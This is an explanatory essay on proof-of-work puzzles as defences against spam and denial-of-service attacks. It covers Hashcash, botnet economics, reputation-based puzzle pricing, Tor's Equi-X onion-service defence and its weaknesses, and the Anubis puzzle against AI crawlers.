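Some puzzles must be solved one step at a time, so a second processor doesn't help. Dwork and Naor's square roots are an example, because most of the roughly one thousand multiplications need the result of the previous one. In 1996 the cryptographers Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed a longer puzzle of this kind, in which the solver repeatedly squares a number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large number. Whoever set the puzzle knows the large number's prime factors and can use them to compute the answer without doing all the squarings.

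Such a puzzle has two advantages for an honest user. It always takes the same number of steps, so bad luck can't make it take three times as long as usual. A graphics card also helps little with a single puzzle, because its thousands of units can't divide up one chain of steps and each unit is slower than an ordinary processor.

But a spammer doesn't need to finish any single puzzle quickly. Different messages have different puzzles, and a computer with n processor cores can work on n of them at once. One large server with 128 cores can therefore solve the million ten-second puzzles a day that would otherwise take 116 single-processor machines. The puzzle still delays each message by ten seconds, which doesn't matter for spam but would matter to someone who has to be first, such as a tout buying concert tickets in the minute they go on sale.

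### Solving puzzles on stolen computers

None of these designs makes puzzles expensive for an attacker who uses other people's machines, because the owners pay for the computers and the electricity. The owners are also unlikely to notice. Laurie and Clayton point out that the mass-mailing viruses of their day were detected because they sent out copies of themselves, which recipients reported. A compromised machine that only solved puzzles would send almost nothing, since the attacker could collect the answers and send the mail from somewhere else. If the program ran at low priority, it would free the processor whenever the owner needed it, as the volunteer project SETI@home did when it searched radio signals for extraterrestrial life.

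A memory-bound puzzle is somewhat easier to notice on a compromised machine. Abadi and colleagues warn that it takes up memory and pushes other programs' data out of the cache, so the computer can feel slow even if the puzzle runs in the background. An honest user's computer can slow down in the same way.

Laurie and Clayton assumed a million compromised machines, and some later botnets have been larger. The US Justice Department reported that the Emotet botnet, which spread by email, had infected more than 1.6 million computers in the months before police took it down in January 2021. In 2024 the department linked another botnet, 911 S5, to more than 19 million internet addresses. The number of computers was probably smaller, since one computer can have many addresses over the years. Google said in a 2025 lawsuit that the BadBox 2.0 botnet had infected more than ten million Android devices,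 many of them cheap television boxes.

With ten million machines, Laurie and Clayton's 346 seconds per message would have to rise to almost an hour. These totals may overstate an attacker's computing power, though, because they don't show how many machines were switched on at once, and television boxes are weak computers.

How much such a botnet can do depends on the puzzle. If all ten million devices were as fast as the phone in the table, together they would compute SHA-1 hashes as fast as about 4,700 graphics cards, which would cost less than $10 million. If the puzzle were RandomX and each device computed 400 hashes a second, the botnet would match about 730,000 desktop computers. A puzzle that is fairer to ordinary devices than plain hashing shifts power from whoever can buy the best hardware to whoever controls the most ordinary devices, who may be a criminal.

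John Levine, an email specialist who reviewed the debate on CircleID, thought that attackers used only a small fraction of their compromised machines at any time and kept the rest in reserve. He also reported that Cynthia Dwork, who had proposed the first puzzles with Naor, agreed in a conversation that compromised machines made proof of work unusable against spam.

### What else could a stolen computer earn?

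The best counterargument is that puzzles can deter even an attacker who uses stolen computers, because processor time used on puzzles can't be used for anything else, such as mining cryptocurrency. If mining earns more than spam, a rational attacker will mine instead, and the puzzle will have prevented the spam even though the attacker never paid for the computers.

Bitcoin is no use for this because purpose-built machines have driven everyone else out of mining. Hashrate Index's *Bitmain Antminer S23* puts mining income in 2026 at $30.47 a day for a quadrillion double hashes a second. The RTX 5090 makes about 13 billion a second, so it would earn 0.04 cents a day, and the laptop would earn about 0.001 cents.

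Monero is more promising, because RandomX still runs well on ordinary processors. It pays miners 0.6 coins about every two minutes, or 432 coins a day. Suppose a coin is worth $300 and all miners together compute five billion hashes a second, which are round numbers for 2025. A desktop that computes 5,500 hashes a second then earns 14 cents a day. At its rated power, the processor alone would use 16 cents' worth of electricity a day. An honest owner would therefore lose money, but a thief keeps all 14 cents.

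The thief's cost is therefore not zero. It is about a seventh of the dollar a day that Laurie and Clayton calculated for a spammer who buys computers. Spread over a day, 14 cents makes a 43-second puzzle worth 0.007 cents and a 346-second puzzle worth 0.056 cents. Dividing what a message earns by 14 cents a day gives the puzzle length above which mining pays better than spam:

| A message earns | Example | Mining pays better if the puzzle takes more than |
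|---|---|---|
| 0.001 cents | Average implied by Rao and Reiley's revenue estimate | 6 seconds |
| 0.005 cents | Usual price in 2004 | 31 seconds |
| 0.02 cents | Fake medicine, at the Buffalo Spammer's response rate | 2 minutes |
| 0.1 cents | Colbert's old price | 10 minutes |
| 0.172 cents | Fake medicine, at Laurie and Clayton's response rate | 18 minutes |

The table is only a rough guide because it compares old spam prices with recent mining income. The reply is still partly convincing. If most spam earns as little as the first two rows suggest, a half-minute puzzle would make sending it less attractive than mining, even on stolen machines. Laurie and Clayton could not have counted on this in 2004 because Bitcoin did not exist until 2009.

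Puzzles fail against the more profitable spam. An 18-minute puzzle would limit a machine to 81 messages a day, not far above the 60 that the average honest machine sent. Puzzles would also raise the price of the remaining spam, so more of it would fall in the lower rows of the table.

The 14 cents may also overstate what the thief gives up. On a computer with a graphics card, the card can search for Hashcash stamps while the main processor mines Monero, with little loss to either. A memory-bound puzzle would prevent some of this, because it competes with RandomX for memory and, unless the thief moves it to the graphics card, for the processor. If Levine is right about the large reserve of unused machines, their controllers are already passing up the mining income, perhaps because a busy machine is easier to detect. They would give up no mining income by solving puzzles, but they would risk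 losing the machine.

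## Could trusted senders have been let off the charge?

Laurie and Clayton assumed that every message would need an equally hard puzzle. Under that assumption, a puzzle hard enough to limit spam from compromised machines would let an honest machine send only about four times as much mail as its owner needed. But mail systems could require a hard puzzle from strangers and an easy one, or none, from senders they had reason to trust.

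Clayton sent the paper to Back before it came out, and Back (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, pointed out that its calculations left out schemes that require a stamp only for introductions. He presumed, without figures, that most email passes between people who already correspond. If only the first message to a new person needed a stamp, senders could tolerate one that took much more computation. But he noted that a spammer could stamp one introduction and then send freely, so the recipient would first have to reply or otherwise show that the mail was welcome. He also noted that online shops write to new customers all the time, so the exemption would help them little. Laurie (2004) answered in the same discussion that such schemes might well change the result, but that he and Clayton had wanted to test proof of work by itself.

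### Liu and Camp's two prices

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, proposed that mail servers set the difficulty of each puzzle according to how much spam had come from the sender's internet address. Companies such as Brightmail and CipherTrust already tracked this, and servers used the data to decide what to block. Liu and Camp accepted Laurie and Clayton's figure of 346 seconds of work per message for compromised machines, and looked for a rule that would require much less work from honest senders.

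Under their simpler rule, a sender with no record must do 350 seconds of computing for each of the first 14 messages. If a spam filter flags none of them, each later message takes 10 seconds. Whenever the filter flags a message, the next 14 take 350 seconds each, whatever they contain.

Liu and Camp assume that the filter flags 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest mail, roughly what vendors claimed at the time. An honest message costs 350 seconds if the filter flagged any of the 14 before it. The chance that it flagged none is 0.99^14, or 87%, so the average price is

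0.87 × 10 + 0.13 × 350 ≈ 54 seconds

Their simulation gave 52. A spammer almost never gets 14 messages in a row past the filter, and pays 349 seconds on average.

With these work requirements, a compromised machine can send 248 messages a day and an uncompromised one about 1,660. The daily limit would affect roughly one in 750 of the British provider's customers, compared with one in 64 when everyone must meet the higher requirement.

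Liu and Camp also tried a sliding scale, on which the computing time required per message falls from 350 to 50 seconds over the first 50 messages. They report that honest senders would spend about 13 seconds on average, which must be a mistake because every message takes at least 50 seconds.

Later that year, in *When Proof of Work Works*, Liu and Camp (2006) varied the assumptions behind the rule that gave senders either a long or a short puzzle. They found that the filter did not have to be nearly perfect. With puzzles of 370 and 20 seconds and a penalty lasting ten messages, a spammer still spent an average of 348 seconds a message when the filter flagged only 60% of spam. False alarms mattered more. With puzzles of 350 and 10 seconds, an honest sender spent 10 seconds a message if the filter raised no false alarms and 42 if it wrongly flagged 1% of honest messages.

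They also varied the length of the penalty. These are the averages for prices of 410 and 10 seconds, with a filter that flags 98% of spam and 1% of honest mail:

| Messages at the high price after a flag | Honest sender pays | Spammer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 seconds | 402 seconds |
| 5 | 29 seconds | 408 seconds |
| 10 | 47 seconds | 409 seconds |
| 20 | 77 seconds | 410 seconds |

Liu and Camp recommend a penalty of ten messages. But with such a good filter, a penalty of one message deters spammers almost as well and requires less than a third as much work from honest senders. A longer penalty helps when the filter is poor. If the filter flagged only 60% of spam, a one-message penalty would let spammers send 40% of their messages with the smaller amount of work.

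### What a stranger pays

These averages describe senders with a long record. In the simulation without false alarms, the average over 10,000 messages was 10.03 seconds, so only about one message can have required the harder puzzle. Under the 14-message rule, a newcomer's first 14 messages take 82 minutes of computing. With 1% false alarms, a newcomer's first 100 messages average about 96 seconds each, compared with 52 for an established sender.

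Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), defends treating newcomers as spammers until they show otherwise. CipherTrust had found that about 30% of email came from unfamiliar internet addresses, and that more than 95% of this mail was malicious. Liu concludes that a new address is about 95% likely to belong to a compromised machine. But the 95% is a share of messages, not addresses. If a compromised machine sent a hundred times as much mail as an honest newcomer, only about 16% of the new addresses would be compromised.

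A better reason to start newcomers on hard puzzles is that a spammer with a bad record could otherwise switch to a new address. Getting round a limit on each identity by creating many identities is called a Sybil attack, and it doesn't help a spammer if every new identity begins with 82 minutes of work.

Liu also considers letting known senders write without doing any work, while strangers must compute for more than 400 seconds per message. Each recipient would keep a personal list of known senders, and a stranger could avoid the work by asking a mutual acquaintance for an introduction. Seven minutes of background computing is tolerable for someone who writes to one new person a week. But a shop would have to do it for every new customer, so each of its machines could confirm at most 216 first orders a day.

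### When a spammer takes over a trusted machine

In CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* (2006), John Levine agreed that Liu and Camp's rule would hold back spammers who carried on as before, but he expected spammers to adapt. They could look up the reputations of the machines they controlled, send from those with good ones, and switch to others when the reputations fell. They already did this to get around blocklists.

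How much spam they could send this way depends on how quickly news that a machine has sent spam reaches other mail servers. If it reaches them at once, the machine sends about one message with a 10-second puzzle before its puzzles become much harder. If it takes an hour, the machine sends 360. A million trusted machines could then send an extra 360 million messages a day. That would more than double the 250 million that Laurie and Clayton were willing to tolerate, though the total would still be less than 2% of the spam sent each day in 2004. The spammer could also use the same machines again, because each owner's next 14 legitimate messages would restore the 10-second puzzle.

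Owners of hijacked computers would have more to complain about. Levine gave the example of a grandmother who can no longer send mail because a spammer has hijacked her computer. Matthew Elvey, a reader, replied that she could still send it, because her computer would only have to work for six minutes on each message to a new recipient. Levine answered that this would give her "plenty of time to wait on hold when she calls to complain". He thought such calls already discouraged internet providers from cutting off infected customers, because answering one cost more than ignoring outsiders' complaints about the spam.

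Another reader, Bill Stewart, objected that home computers usually send mail through their provider's server, so the server would probably solve the puzzles. That would spare the grandmother's computer, but all the provider's customers would share one reputation. At 52 seconds a message, a provider that sends a million messages a day would need about 600 processors for the puzzles.

### What the puzzle adds to the filter

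Liu and Camp's rule requires a spam filter, which mail servers could use to delete spam without any puzzle. A filter that catches 99% of spam would have let through about 470 million of the 47 billion spam messages sent each day in 2004. If the puzzle had also limited a million compromised machines to 248 messages each a day, in theory only about 2.5 million would have got through, almost 200 times fewer.

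But servers could get the same reduction by accepting no more than 250 messages a day from any address without a good record. They would have to pool their counts, because a spammer writes to thousands of servers, but Liu and Camp's rule already requires them to pool reputations. Levine made a similar point on CircleID ("If you have to do all the same stuff anyway, why bother?") about providers, which could limit their own customers with a timer.

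*Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* (Gardner-Stephen, 2007) proposed a scheme that needs no records of senders. The receiving server runs its filter on each message, and only if the message looks like spam does it require the sender to solve a puzzle that takes about an hour. An honest sender whose message the filter wrongly flags can solve the puzzle or reword the message, whereas an ordinary filter might delete it. Servers could therefore use stricter filters. A server could reasonably require a puzzle for every message with a 5% chance of being spam, but nobody would want it to delete all those messages.

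If the filter is right 99.9% of the time, one honest message in a thousand requires an hour of computing. The average is 3.6 seconds per message, which allows 24,000 messages a day. A spammer who solves the puzzles can send 24 a day from each machine. Ten million compromised machines could therefore send 240 million spam messages a day, ten times Gardner-Stephen's figure.

Spammers would do better not to solve the puzzles. They could abandon any message that the filter flags and try the next one. A machine that tries 47,000 messages a day this way would get 47 past a 99.9% filter and 2,350 past a 95% filter. Gardner-Stephen suggests temporarily blocking machines that keep declining puzzles. This would stop a spammer who tries one server repeatedly, but it would work less well against one who spreads the attempts over thousands of servers. So the amount of spam that gets through depends mostly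 on the filter, and the puzzle mainly helps honest senders deliver messages that the filter wrongly flagged.

### Stamps as evidence for a spam filter

Back had already suggested using Hashcash this way in *using PoW + filters to avoid false positives* (2003). He expected filters and blocklists to lose more and more real mail, and wanted them to exempt messages that carried a stamp. This doesn't require everyone to take part, because a sender benefits as soon as some recipients' filters recognise stamps, and people who don't use stamps are no worse off. A year later, Back said he was promoting Hashcash as a way to reduce false positives, not as a requirement, because too few people used it.

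SpamAssassin, a free filter that many mail servers run, adopted the idea in 2004. It gives a message points for suspicious features and by default treats a total of 5 or more as spam. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file*, its developers tuned the points so that it would wrongly flag about one honest message in 2,500. A valid stamp counted in a message's favour. Apache SpamAssassin's *Hashcash rules* (2004) has a separate rule for each size of stamp from 20 to 25 bits, another for larger stamps, and one that cancels the credit if the stamp has already appeared on another message.

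The benefit to an honest sender was small. Someone who sends 60 messages a day would lose one to such a filter about every six weeks. A 20-bit stamp took about a second on a 600 MHz computer, so stamping all 2,500 messages sent in that time would take 42 minutes of background computing. But a compromised machine of the same speed could make 86,400 stamps a day, more than enough for the 21,000 messages that each exploited machine at the British provider sent. A filter that gave 20-bit stamps enough credit to let through every honest message would also have let through stamped spam.

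Few people seem to have used Hashcash stamps. In *Remove HashCash support from trunk*, Krohns (2019) proposed deleting support for them from SpamAssassin and wrote, "I don't think anyone used this even 15 years ago." Another developer no longer knew what the feature did. Nobody in the discussion defended it, and SpamAssassin 4.0.0 came out without it in December 2022.

Mozilla never built support for Hashcash stamps into its Thunderbird mail program. The user ivarBZ asked for it in 2003, in *Request : Support for HashCash type of SPAM protection*. A developer closed the request about six years later, saying that stamps would be practical only if nearly everyone adopted them. Others objected that SpamAssassin already gave credit for them. Volunteers had meanwhile written an add-on, Penny Post, but it included the table for a memory-bound puzzle, which made it a 16-megabyte download for a 6-megabyte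 mail program.

Microsoft's researchers had a more ambitious plan, the Penny Black project. As Liu describes it, a central server would issue a ticket for each message in return for some kind of work, and the recipient would check the ticket with the server. Senders would have accounts, so the server could require different amounts of work from them. But whoever ran the server could learn who wrote to whom, and Liu doubted that Microsoft's competitors would accept that.

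The ticket server remained a research project, but Microsoft put a simpler puzzle into Outlook 2007, which attached a "postmark" to outgoing mail. O'Reilly's *Use an E-mail Postmark* reports that the feature was on by default. Microsoft's mail server, Exchange 2007, could check the postmarks, and Microsoft's *How to Enable or Disable Outlook E-Mail Postmark Validation* says this was meant to reduce false alarms. Microsoft dropped the postmark in Outlook 2010. Office Watch, a newsletter about Microsoft's office software, says this was because faster computers could generate postmarks too quickly.

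### What did keep spam out of inboxes

Spam still makes up nearly half of all email, but much less of it now reaches readers. Google reported in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox.

Modern spam filters combine many kinds of evidence. LWN's *Apache SpamAssassin 4.0.0 released* (2022) lists text and header analysis, statistics learned from earlier mail, shared databases of known spam, and blocklists of internet addresses. In SpamAssassin's scoring, a listing on one blocklist can add 2.7 of the 5 points needed by default to mark a message as spam.

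The release that removed Hashcash also added a check for DMARC, a sender authentication system. DMARC lets the owner of a domain such as example.com tell other servers what to do with mail that falsely claims to come from it. A spammer can still register a new domain and authenticate its mail, but filters can then attach a reputation to a domain that others can't easily forge.

Action against botnets also reduced spam, at least for a while. In November 2008, two network providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled several large botnets. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight, then returned to about its old level within several months as spammers found new hosts.

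### Why postage in real money did not spread

Charging money avoids the problem of fast and slow computers, and a one-cent charge would have exceeded the margin on almost all spam. Campus Technology's *Pay Per Send* (2004) discussed the idea after Bill Gates raised it at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In slides for their May 2004 talk, Laurie and Clayton calculated that one cent per email would total $91 billion a year.

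Collecting a cent is also expensive. Levine (2004) wrote that after a decade of research on tiny payments, every system he knew of still cost ten times as much as the payments it handled. In a separate estimate, he imagined 10 billion stamped messages a day and a bank that had to handle each stamp for about a hundredth of a cent. Every mistake would cost somebody real money.

In *My take on e-postage*, Morton (2004) suggested selling stamps in blocks of a thousand, so that nobody would have to make a one-cent payment. That makes stamps cheaper to buy, but each one must still be checked. Unlike a Hashcash stamp, a stamp worth money can be sent to any recipient, so a central register has to record when it has been spent.

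Compromised machines would be a problem here too, since a spammer could spend the owner's money. At one cent each, the 21,000 messages a day that an exploited machine sent would cost its owner $210 a day. The owner would at least notice, and buying stamps in blocks would limit the loss. But providers would have to handle many disputed bills.

Refunds were supposed to make postage more acceptable. The company Vanquish patented a scheme in which the sender lost the money only if the recipient did not want the message. Levine calls it a complete failure. In *History of the Economics of the Internet?* (July 2026), he wrote that he would change little in his 2003 case against email postage, apart from adding a few zeros to some of the numbers.

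## Have puzzles worked better against denial-of-service attacks?

In a denial-of-service attack, somebody sends a server so many requests that it has little capacity left for anyone else. The website's operator needs to let real visitors in, which is easier than stopping spam, where a puzzle has to make nearly every unwanted message unprofitable. Ari Juels and John Brainard of the security company RSA designed puzzles against denial-of-service attacks in 1999, and the anonymity network Tor has offered one to the websites it hosts since 2023.

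*Client Puzzles* (Juels and Brainard, 1999) compares the attacker to a saboteur who phones a restaurant and books every table under false names. Its main example is SYN flooding. When a computer asks to open an internet connection, the server sets aside some memory, replies and waits for a confirmation. The attacker keeps sending requests and never confirms them, so the server runs out of memory for new connections. This happened to Panix, an internet provider in New York, in September 1996.

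### Why overload is an easier problem than spam

Laurie and Clayton had to work out the right difficulty for email puzzles from rough estimates of what spammers earned, but a server's operator knows how many requests the server can handle and can see when there are too many. The server can make the puzzle harder until the load is manageable and stop requiring it when the attack ends, so honest visitors have to solve puzzles only during an attack.

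The attacker's profit margin also matters less. People flood websites out of revenge, for political reasons or to extort money, and no single request earns them anything. An attack's success depends on how many requests the attackers' machines can send compared with everyone else's.

Suppose 10,000 compromised machines each send 1,000 requests a second to a server that can handle 1,000 a second in total. The server also has 1,000 honest users, who each send one request a second. Honest users then send about 0.01% of the 10,001,000 requests that arrive each second. If the server picks requests at random, an honest user waits 2.8 hours on average to get through.

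Now the server requires a puzzle that takes every machine one second to solve. Each attacking machine can send only one valid request a second, so honest users send 1,000 of the 11,000 requests, or about 9%, and get through after 11 seconds on average.

| Situation | Valid attack requests per second | Honest share | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No puzzle | 10,000,000 | 0.01% | 2.8 hours |
| One-second puzzle | 10,000 | 9% | 11 seconds |
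| Same puzzle, attackers' machines four times as fast | 40,000 | 2.4% | 41 seconds |
| Same puzzle, a million attacking machines | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 17 minutes |

The puzzle makes the machines equal, but it does not separate good requests from bad ones. In the second row, 91% of the requests the server handles still come from the attackers. An inbox that was 91% spam would be close to useless, but people can use a website that opens after 11 seconds, because a false request only takes up a place. A puzzle could likewise help a service that too many AI agents are using at once, but it would not make a fraudulent email from one of them any less harmful.

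The example assumes that the server needs almost no work to discard requests that lack a solution. The attackers can still send ten million such requests a second, and if these fill the server's internet connection, the puzzle cannot help.

### Juels and Brainard's client puzzles

A server that had to remember every puzzle it set would be as easy to overload as before. Juels and Brainard's server therefore stores nothing until it has received a correct answer:

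1. A visitor's computer asks for a connection. The server hashes a secret of its own together with the time and the details of the request, which gives a number x. It then hashes x to get y.
2. The server sends the visitor the time, y, and x with k of its bits missing. It sets aside no memory for the connection.
3. The visitor's computer tries one combination of the missing bits after another until the completed number hashes to y. There are 2^k combinations, and on average it has to try about half of them.
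4. The visitor sends back the answer with the time and the original request. The server uses its secret to compute x again and compares.
5. If the answer is right, recent and not already used, the server sets aside memory for the connection.

The time limit, part of the method Juels and Brainard patented in *Cryptographic countermeasures against connection depletion attacks* (2007), stops an attacker from saving up solutions for a later attack. They also split each puzzle into several smaller ones so that the total work varies less. Solving eight puzzles with 16 missing bits each takes about 262,000 attempts in total on average and never more than 524,288, whereas a Hashcash search has no upper limit.

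How hard the puzzle must be depends on the server's memory. Suppose a server has room for 10,000 unconfirmed connections and keeps each for 60 seconds. An attacker can keep it full with 167 requests a second, which one ordinary computer can send. If every request takes ten seconds of computing, the attacker needs about 1,670 computers, while an honest visitor waits ten seconds once.

### Why the web did not adopt them

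Researchers later designed puzzles for TCP, the protocol that opens most internet connections, and for TLS, which encrypts them. In 2003 Wang and Reiter proposed a puzzle auction, in which the server first handles the requests that solved the hardest puzzles, and a computer that gets no answer tries again with a harder one.

Hardly anyone used these designs. *Onions Got Puzzled* (Lee, Kim and Kang, 2025) attributes this mainly to the delay for legitimate users, who find even a few extra seconds frustrating, and to the trouble of setting the difficulty. Website operators also had alternatives that required no extra work from visitors, such as limiting the requests from each internet address or spreading the load over many servers. Against SYN flooding, a server can use "SYN cookies", which let it avoid storing anything about a connection until the visitor confirms it.

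Puzzles also need support in the visitor's software, which usually requires a common standard. Engineers agreed on one in 2016 for the protocol that sets up many VPN connections, but it was not then used on a large scale. A proposal for TLS, *TLS Client Puzzles Extension* (Nygren, Erb and colleagues, 2016), expired in July 2017. Venhoek, Bokslag and colleagues (2024) revived it under the same title, and their version was set to expire in May 2025. According to the Tor Project's *Proof Of Work (PoW) for Onion Services FAQ*, nobody seemed to be actively developing such proposals in May 2026.

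### Why Tor needed a puzzle

Tor passes traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, called relays, so that a website cannot see its visitors' internet addresses. An onion service is a website or other service inside Tor that also hides its own location. To reach one, a visitor's Tor program chooses a relay as a meeting point and sends the service an introduction request that names the relay. The service must then build its own chain of relays to the meeting point. This takes far more work than sending the request, so attackers can disable a service by flooding it with introduction requests.

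The usual defences do not work for onion services. An onion service cannot limit requests per address because it does not receive visitors' addresses, and it cannot show a visitor a CAPTCHA until it has built the chain of relays that connects them. Visitors are also used to waiting. Lee and colleagues found that connecting to an onion service takes about ten seconds, compared with two or three for an ordinary website.

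Tor released its puzzle in August 2023 after about three years of development. A bot can solve the puzzle just as well as a person can, so the announcement, *Introducing Proof-of-Work Defense for Onion Services* (pavel, 2023), is wrong to claim that a solved puzzle proves a user is genuine. The Tor Project's FAQ more accurately describes the puzzle as a way to prioritise effort but "not a way to verify users".

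### Equi-X

A programmer known as tevador designed the puzzle, Equi-X, for Tor. It is based on Equihash, the memory-dependent puzzle that Zcash adopted. The visitor's computer hashes the numbers from 0 to 65,535 and looks for eight whose hashes add up to a binary number ending in 60 zeros.

It builds these groups of eight in stages. The 65,536 hashes form about 2^31 pairs, and one pair in 2^15 has a sum ending in 15 zeros, which leaves about 2^16 pairs. Joining these into groups of four whose sums end in 30 zeros again leaves about 2^16. The last stage joins the groups of four into groups of eight and needs 30 more zeros, so about 2^31/2^30 = 2 solutions remain. The computer needs memory for these lists, but the service only has to hash eight numbers to check a solution.

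Each run of the puzzle uses a new, randomly generated program as its hash function. As with RandomX, a chip designed for the puzzle would have to resemble an ordinary processor.

One run takes only 5 to 30 milliseconds, so a harder puzzle requires more solutions. The Tor Project's *Onion service proof-of-work* explains that the visitor's program first chooses an effort E, Tor's name for the difficulty, and makes it part of the puzzle. The program then hashes each Equi-X solution to get a number R between 0 and 2^32 − 1. The solution counts only if R × E is less than 2^32. The chance of that is about 1/E, so the program needs E solutions on average. The effort can rise by one at a time, whereas each extra zero in Hashcash doubles the work. Because E is part of the puzzle, nobody can claim a higher effort after a lucky hash.

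The Tor Project's FAQ reports 250 solutions a second on a fast desktop processor and 87 on a 2018 phone. An effort of 10,000, the most that Tor's own software will attempt, therefore takes 40 seconds on the desktop and 115 on the phone. This gap is smaller than the one Dwork and colleagues measured for their memory-bound puzzle. But processors that cannot run the fast version of the hash function take 10 to 40 times as long, and their users may be unable to connect during an attack.

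### A queue ordered by effort

A service with the defence switched on puts introduction requests in a queue and handles those with the highest effort first, up to 250 a second by default. A request without a solution counts as zero effort and goes to the back. When the queue is too full, the service discards the lowest-effort half.

Visitors can in principle choose any effort. The Tor Project's *Common protocol* describes this as bidding, and a program that fails to connect is supposed to retry with up to twice the effort. Retrying works poorly in the current software, so nearly everyone uses the effort the service suggests.

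The service first suggests zero effort, then revises its suggestion every five minutes. If requests with the suggested effort are piling up or getting discarded, it divides the total effort of all the requests it received by the number it handled. The new suggestion is either that result or the old suggestion plus one, whichever is higher. Each time the queue is almost empty at a revision, the service cuts the suggestion by a third, until visitors no longer need to solve anything.

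Suppose, for example, that a service can handle 75,000 requests in five minutes. If 150,000 arrive, each with an effort of 20, the new suggested effort is 150,000 × 20/75,000 = 40. With the same computing power, the senders can now make only 75,000 requests, which the service can handle.

To shut out an honest user, an attacker has to fill all 250 places a second with requests of higher effort. This takes about 250 equally fast processor cores for every second the user computes, running for as long as the attack lasts. Shutting out a user who computes for 40 seconds therefore takes about 10,000 cores, which Lee and colleagues estimate would cost $479 an hour to rent. This is the highest level of attack. If the user is on a phone, the attacker needs only about a third as many fast cores for the same waiting time.

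Ten thousand cores is a lot to rent, but some botnets have had millions of machines. According to the Tor Project's FAQ, a botnet's owner would give up mining income and risk detection by attacking, but the puzzle is meant for small botnets, and a large one would require more tools.

### What happened in tests

Lee and colleagues ran their own onion service on the live Tor network and flooded it for 24 hours from 30 processor cores. Meanwhile, they connected to it 100 times with the Tor Browser on an ordinary desktop computer. With the puzzle, connecting took only a few seconds longer than it did without an attack. When they repeated the attack on a service without the puzzle, most attempts exceeded the browser's 90-second limit.

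This is good evidence that the puzzle works against a small attacker. But the formula above implies that 30 cores can shut out only users who compute for less than about an eighth of a second, so the result does not show how well a service would survive a large botnet. The Tor Project also has little evidence on whether the puzzle deters attackers, because deterred attacks are hard to count.

Lee and colleagues also found that, for a couple of dollars an hour, an attacker could trick a service into suggesting a very high effort without overloading it. Desktop users then waited more than 30 seconds on average, and about one in ten failed to connect. On two slower phones, the average wait exceeded 90 seconds.

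The attack exploited details of the five-minute rule, but Lee and colleagues argue that no rule can avoid the problem entirely. Let α be the fraction of the five minutes during which the attacker floods the service, and β(α) the effort that the service then suggests, relative to the effort the attacker spent. The highest value β can reach is γ. They measure resistance to overload by the area under the curve of β, and resistance to false alarms by the area between the curve and γ:

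∫β dα + ∫(γ − β) dα = γ, with α running from 0 to 1

The two kinds of resistance have a fixed sum, so a rule that increases one reduces the other. This follows directly from how they are defined, but the tradeoff is also a real problem for the service. If the service reacts strongly to a short burst of requests, an attacker can use one to make the puzzle harder for everybody. If it reacts weakly, attackers can flood it in short bursts without making the puzzle much harder.

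The dilemma is worse for Tor than for an ordinary website, which can set a different puzzle difficulty for each visitor and change it immediately. An onion service has to publish one suggested difficulty for everyone and can update it only every few minutes.

A better rule can still make the trick expensive. Lee and colleagues designed one that raises the trick's cost to $383 an hour, or 80% of the cost of a straightforward flood. *Updating the Proof-of-Work Control Loop* (Aptekar-Cassels, 2025) proposed another rule for Tor, which would give each request the same weight no matter when it arrived within the five minutes. It would also treat any effort above 10,000 as 10,000, so that attackers with modified software could not outbid everyone else. The Tor Project was still redesigning the system in July 2025.

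Publishing the effort also weakens privacy, because it reveals how busy a service is. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services* that someone with access to a large internet provider's traffic records could use this information to find the hidden location of a service under attack.

Operators have still adopted the puzzle. The CIA's onion site uses it, as do some newsrooms that run SecureDrop, a system for receiving leaked documents. The developers of the main Bitcoin software added support for it in March 2026, according to Bitcoin Index's *Bitcoin Core Enables Tor Proof-of-Work Defenses for Hidden Services*.

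### Letting Bitcoin miners do the work

In all these designs, an honest sender has to do as much work per request as an attacker. *SPARE* (Yari and Khabbazian, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this for small networked devices such as electricity meters and farm sensors. These devices check a digital signature on every command to make sure it comes from their operator. The check takes 260 milliseconds on a common type of chip, so an attacker can keep a device busy or drain its battery by sending commands with false signatures.

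SPARE makes use of hashes that Bitcoin miners would otherwise throw away. Many hashes that miss Bitcoin's very low threshold are still low enough to serve as the solution to an easier puzzle:

1. The sender signs a command and sends its hash and the signature to a miner that the device trusts for this purpose.
2. The miner checks the signature and puts a short code for the request into the block of transactions it is working on. It then goes on mining as usual.
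3. When an attempt falls below the device's easier threshold, the miner returns it to the sender with a proof that it contains the code.
4. The sender attaches this to the command. The device checks it in 0.84 milliseconds, and checks the signature only if it is valid.

In Yari and Khabbazian's example, the puzzle takes about 16 trillion hashes. A modern mining machine solves it in 33 milliseconds on average, a fast graphics card in 25 minutes, and a desktop processor in 29 hours. An attacker cannot use other miners' solutions, because each solution must name a trusted miner as the recipient of any Bitcoin reward.

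However, an attacker could buy a mining machine like the one in the example, which would produce 30 solutions a second. Four false signatures a second are enough to keep the device fully occupied. The defence therefore needs a trusted miner with much more mining power than the attacker. A miner with 0.01% of all Bitcoin mining power could solve a puzzle about 190 times as hard in the same 33 milliseconds, and the attacker's single machine would need about six seconds for each solution.

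SPARE also assumes that the device already knows which senders and miners to trust. Honest senders are exempt from the work because they have a key on the device's list, so the scheme does not help a stranger contacting the device for the first time. Miners would serve trusted customers freely and make others pay in advance for a number of requests. At least one trusted miner must be reachable whenever a sender needs it. If an attacker blocks the miners' replies, the device has to go back to checking every signature. Yari and Khabbazian tested the scheme with ordinary mining software and a simulated mining pool, not with a commercial miner.

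## What happened when websites set puzzles for AI crawlers?

Client puzzles didn't spread on the ordinary web until 2025, when crawlers collecting pages for AI companies were overloading small websites. Xe Iaso, a software developer, released a program called Anubis that January after crawlers swamped Iaso's source code server. Iaso writes in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that most of these crawlers ignore robots.txt, the file in which a site lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. Some request the same link several times a second.

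Anubis runs between a website and its visitors, and makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before passing the request on. The Linux kernel project, the GNOME desktop project and Duke University's libraries all adopted it within six months.

### Who gets a puzzle

Each request from a browser or crawler includes a "user agent", a short text that names the software. Nearly all browsers include the word "Mozilla" in it, and most crawlers do the same to look like browsers. The first version of Anubis gave a puzzle to every visitor whose user agent contained "Mozilla" and let everyone else through.

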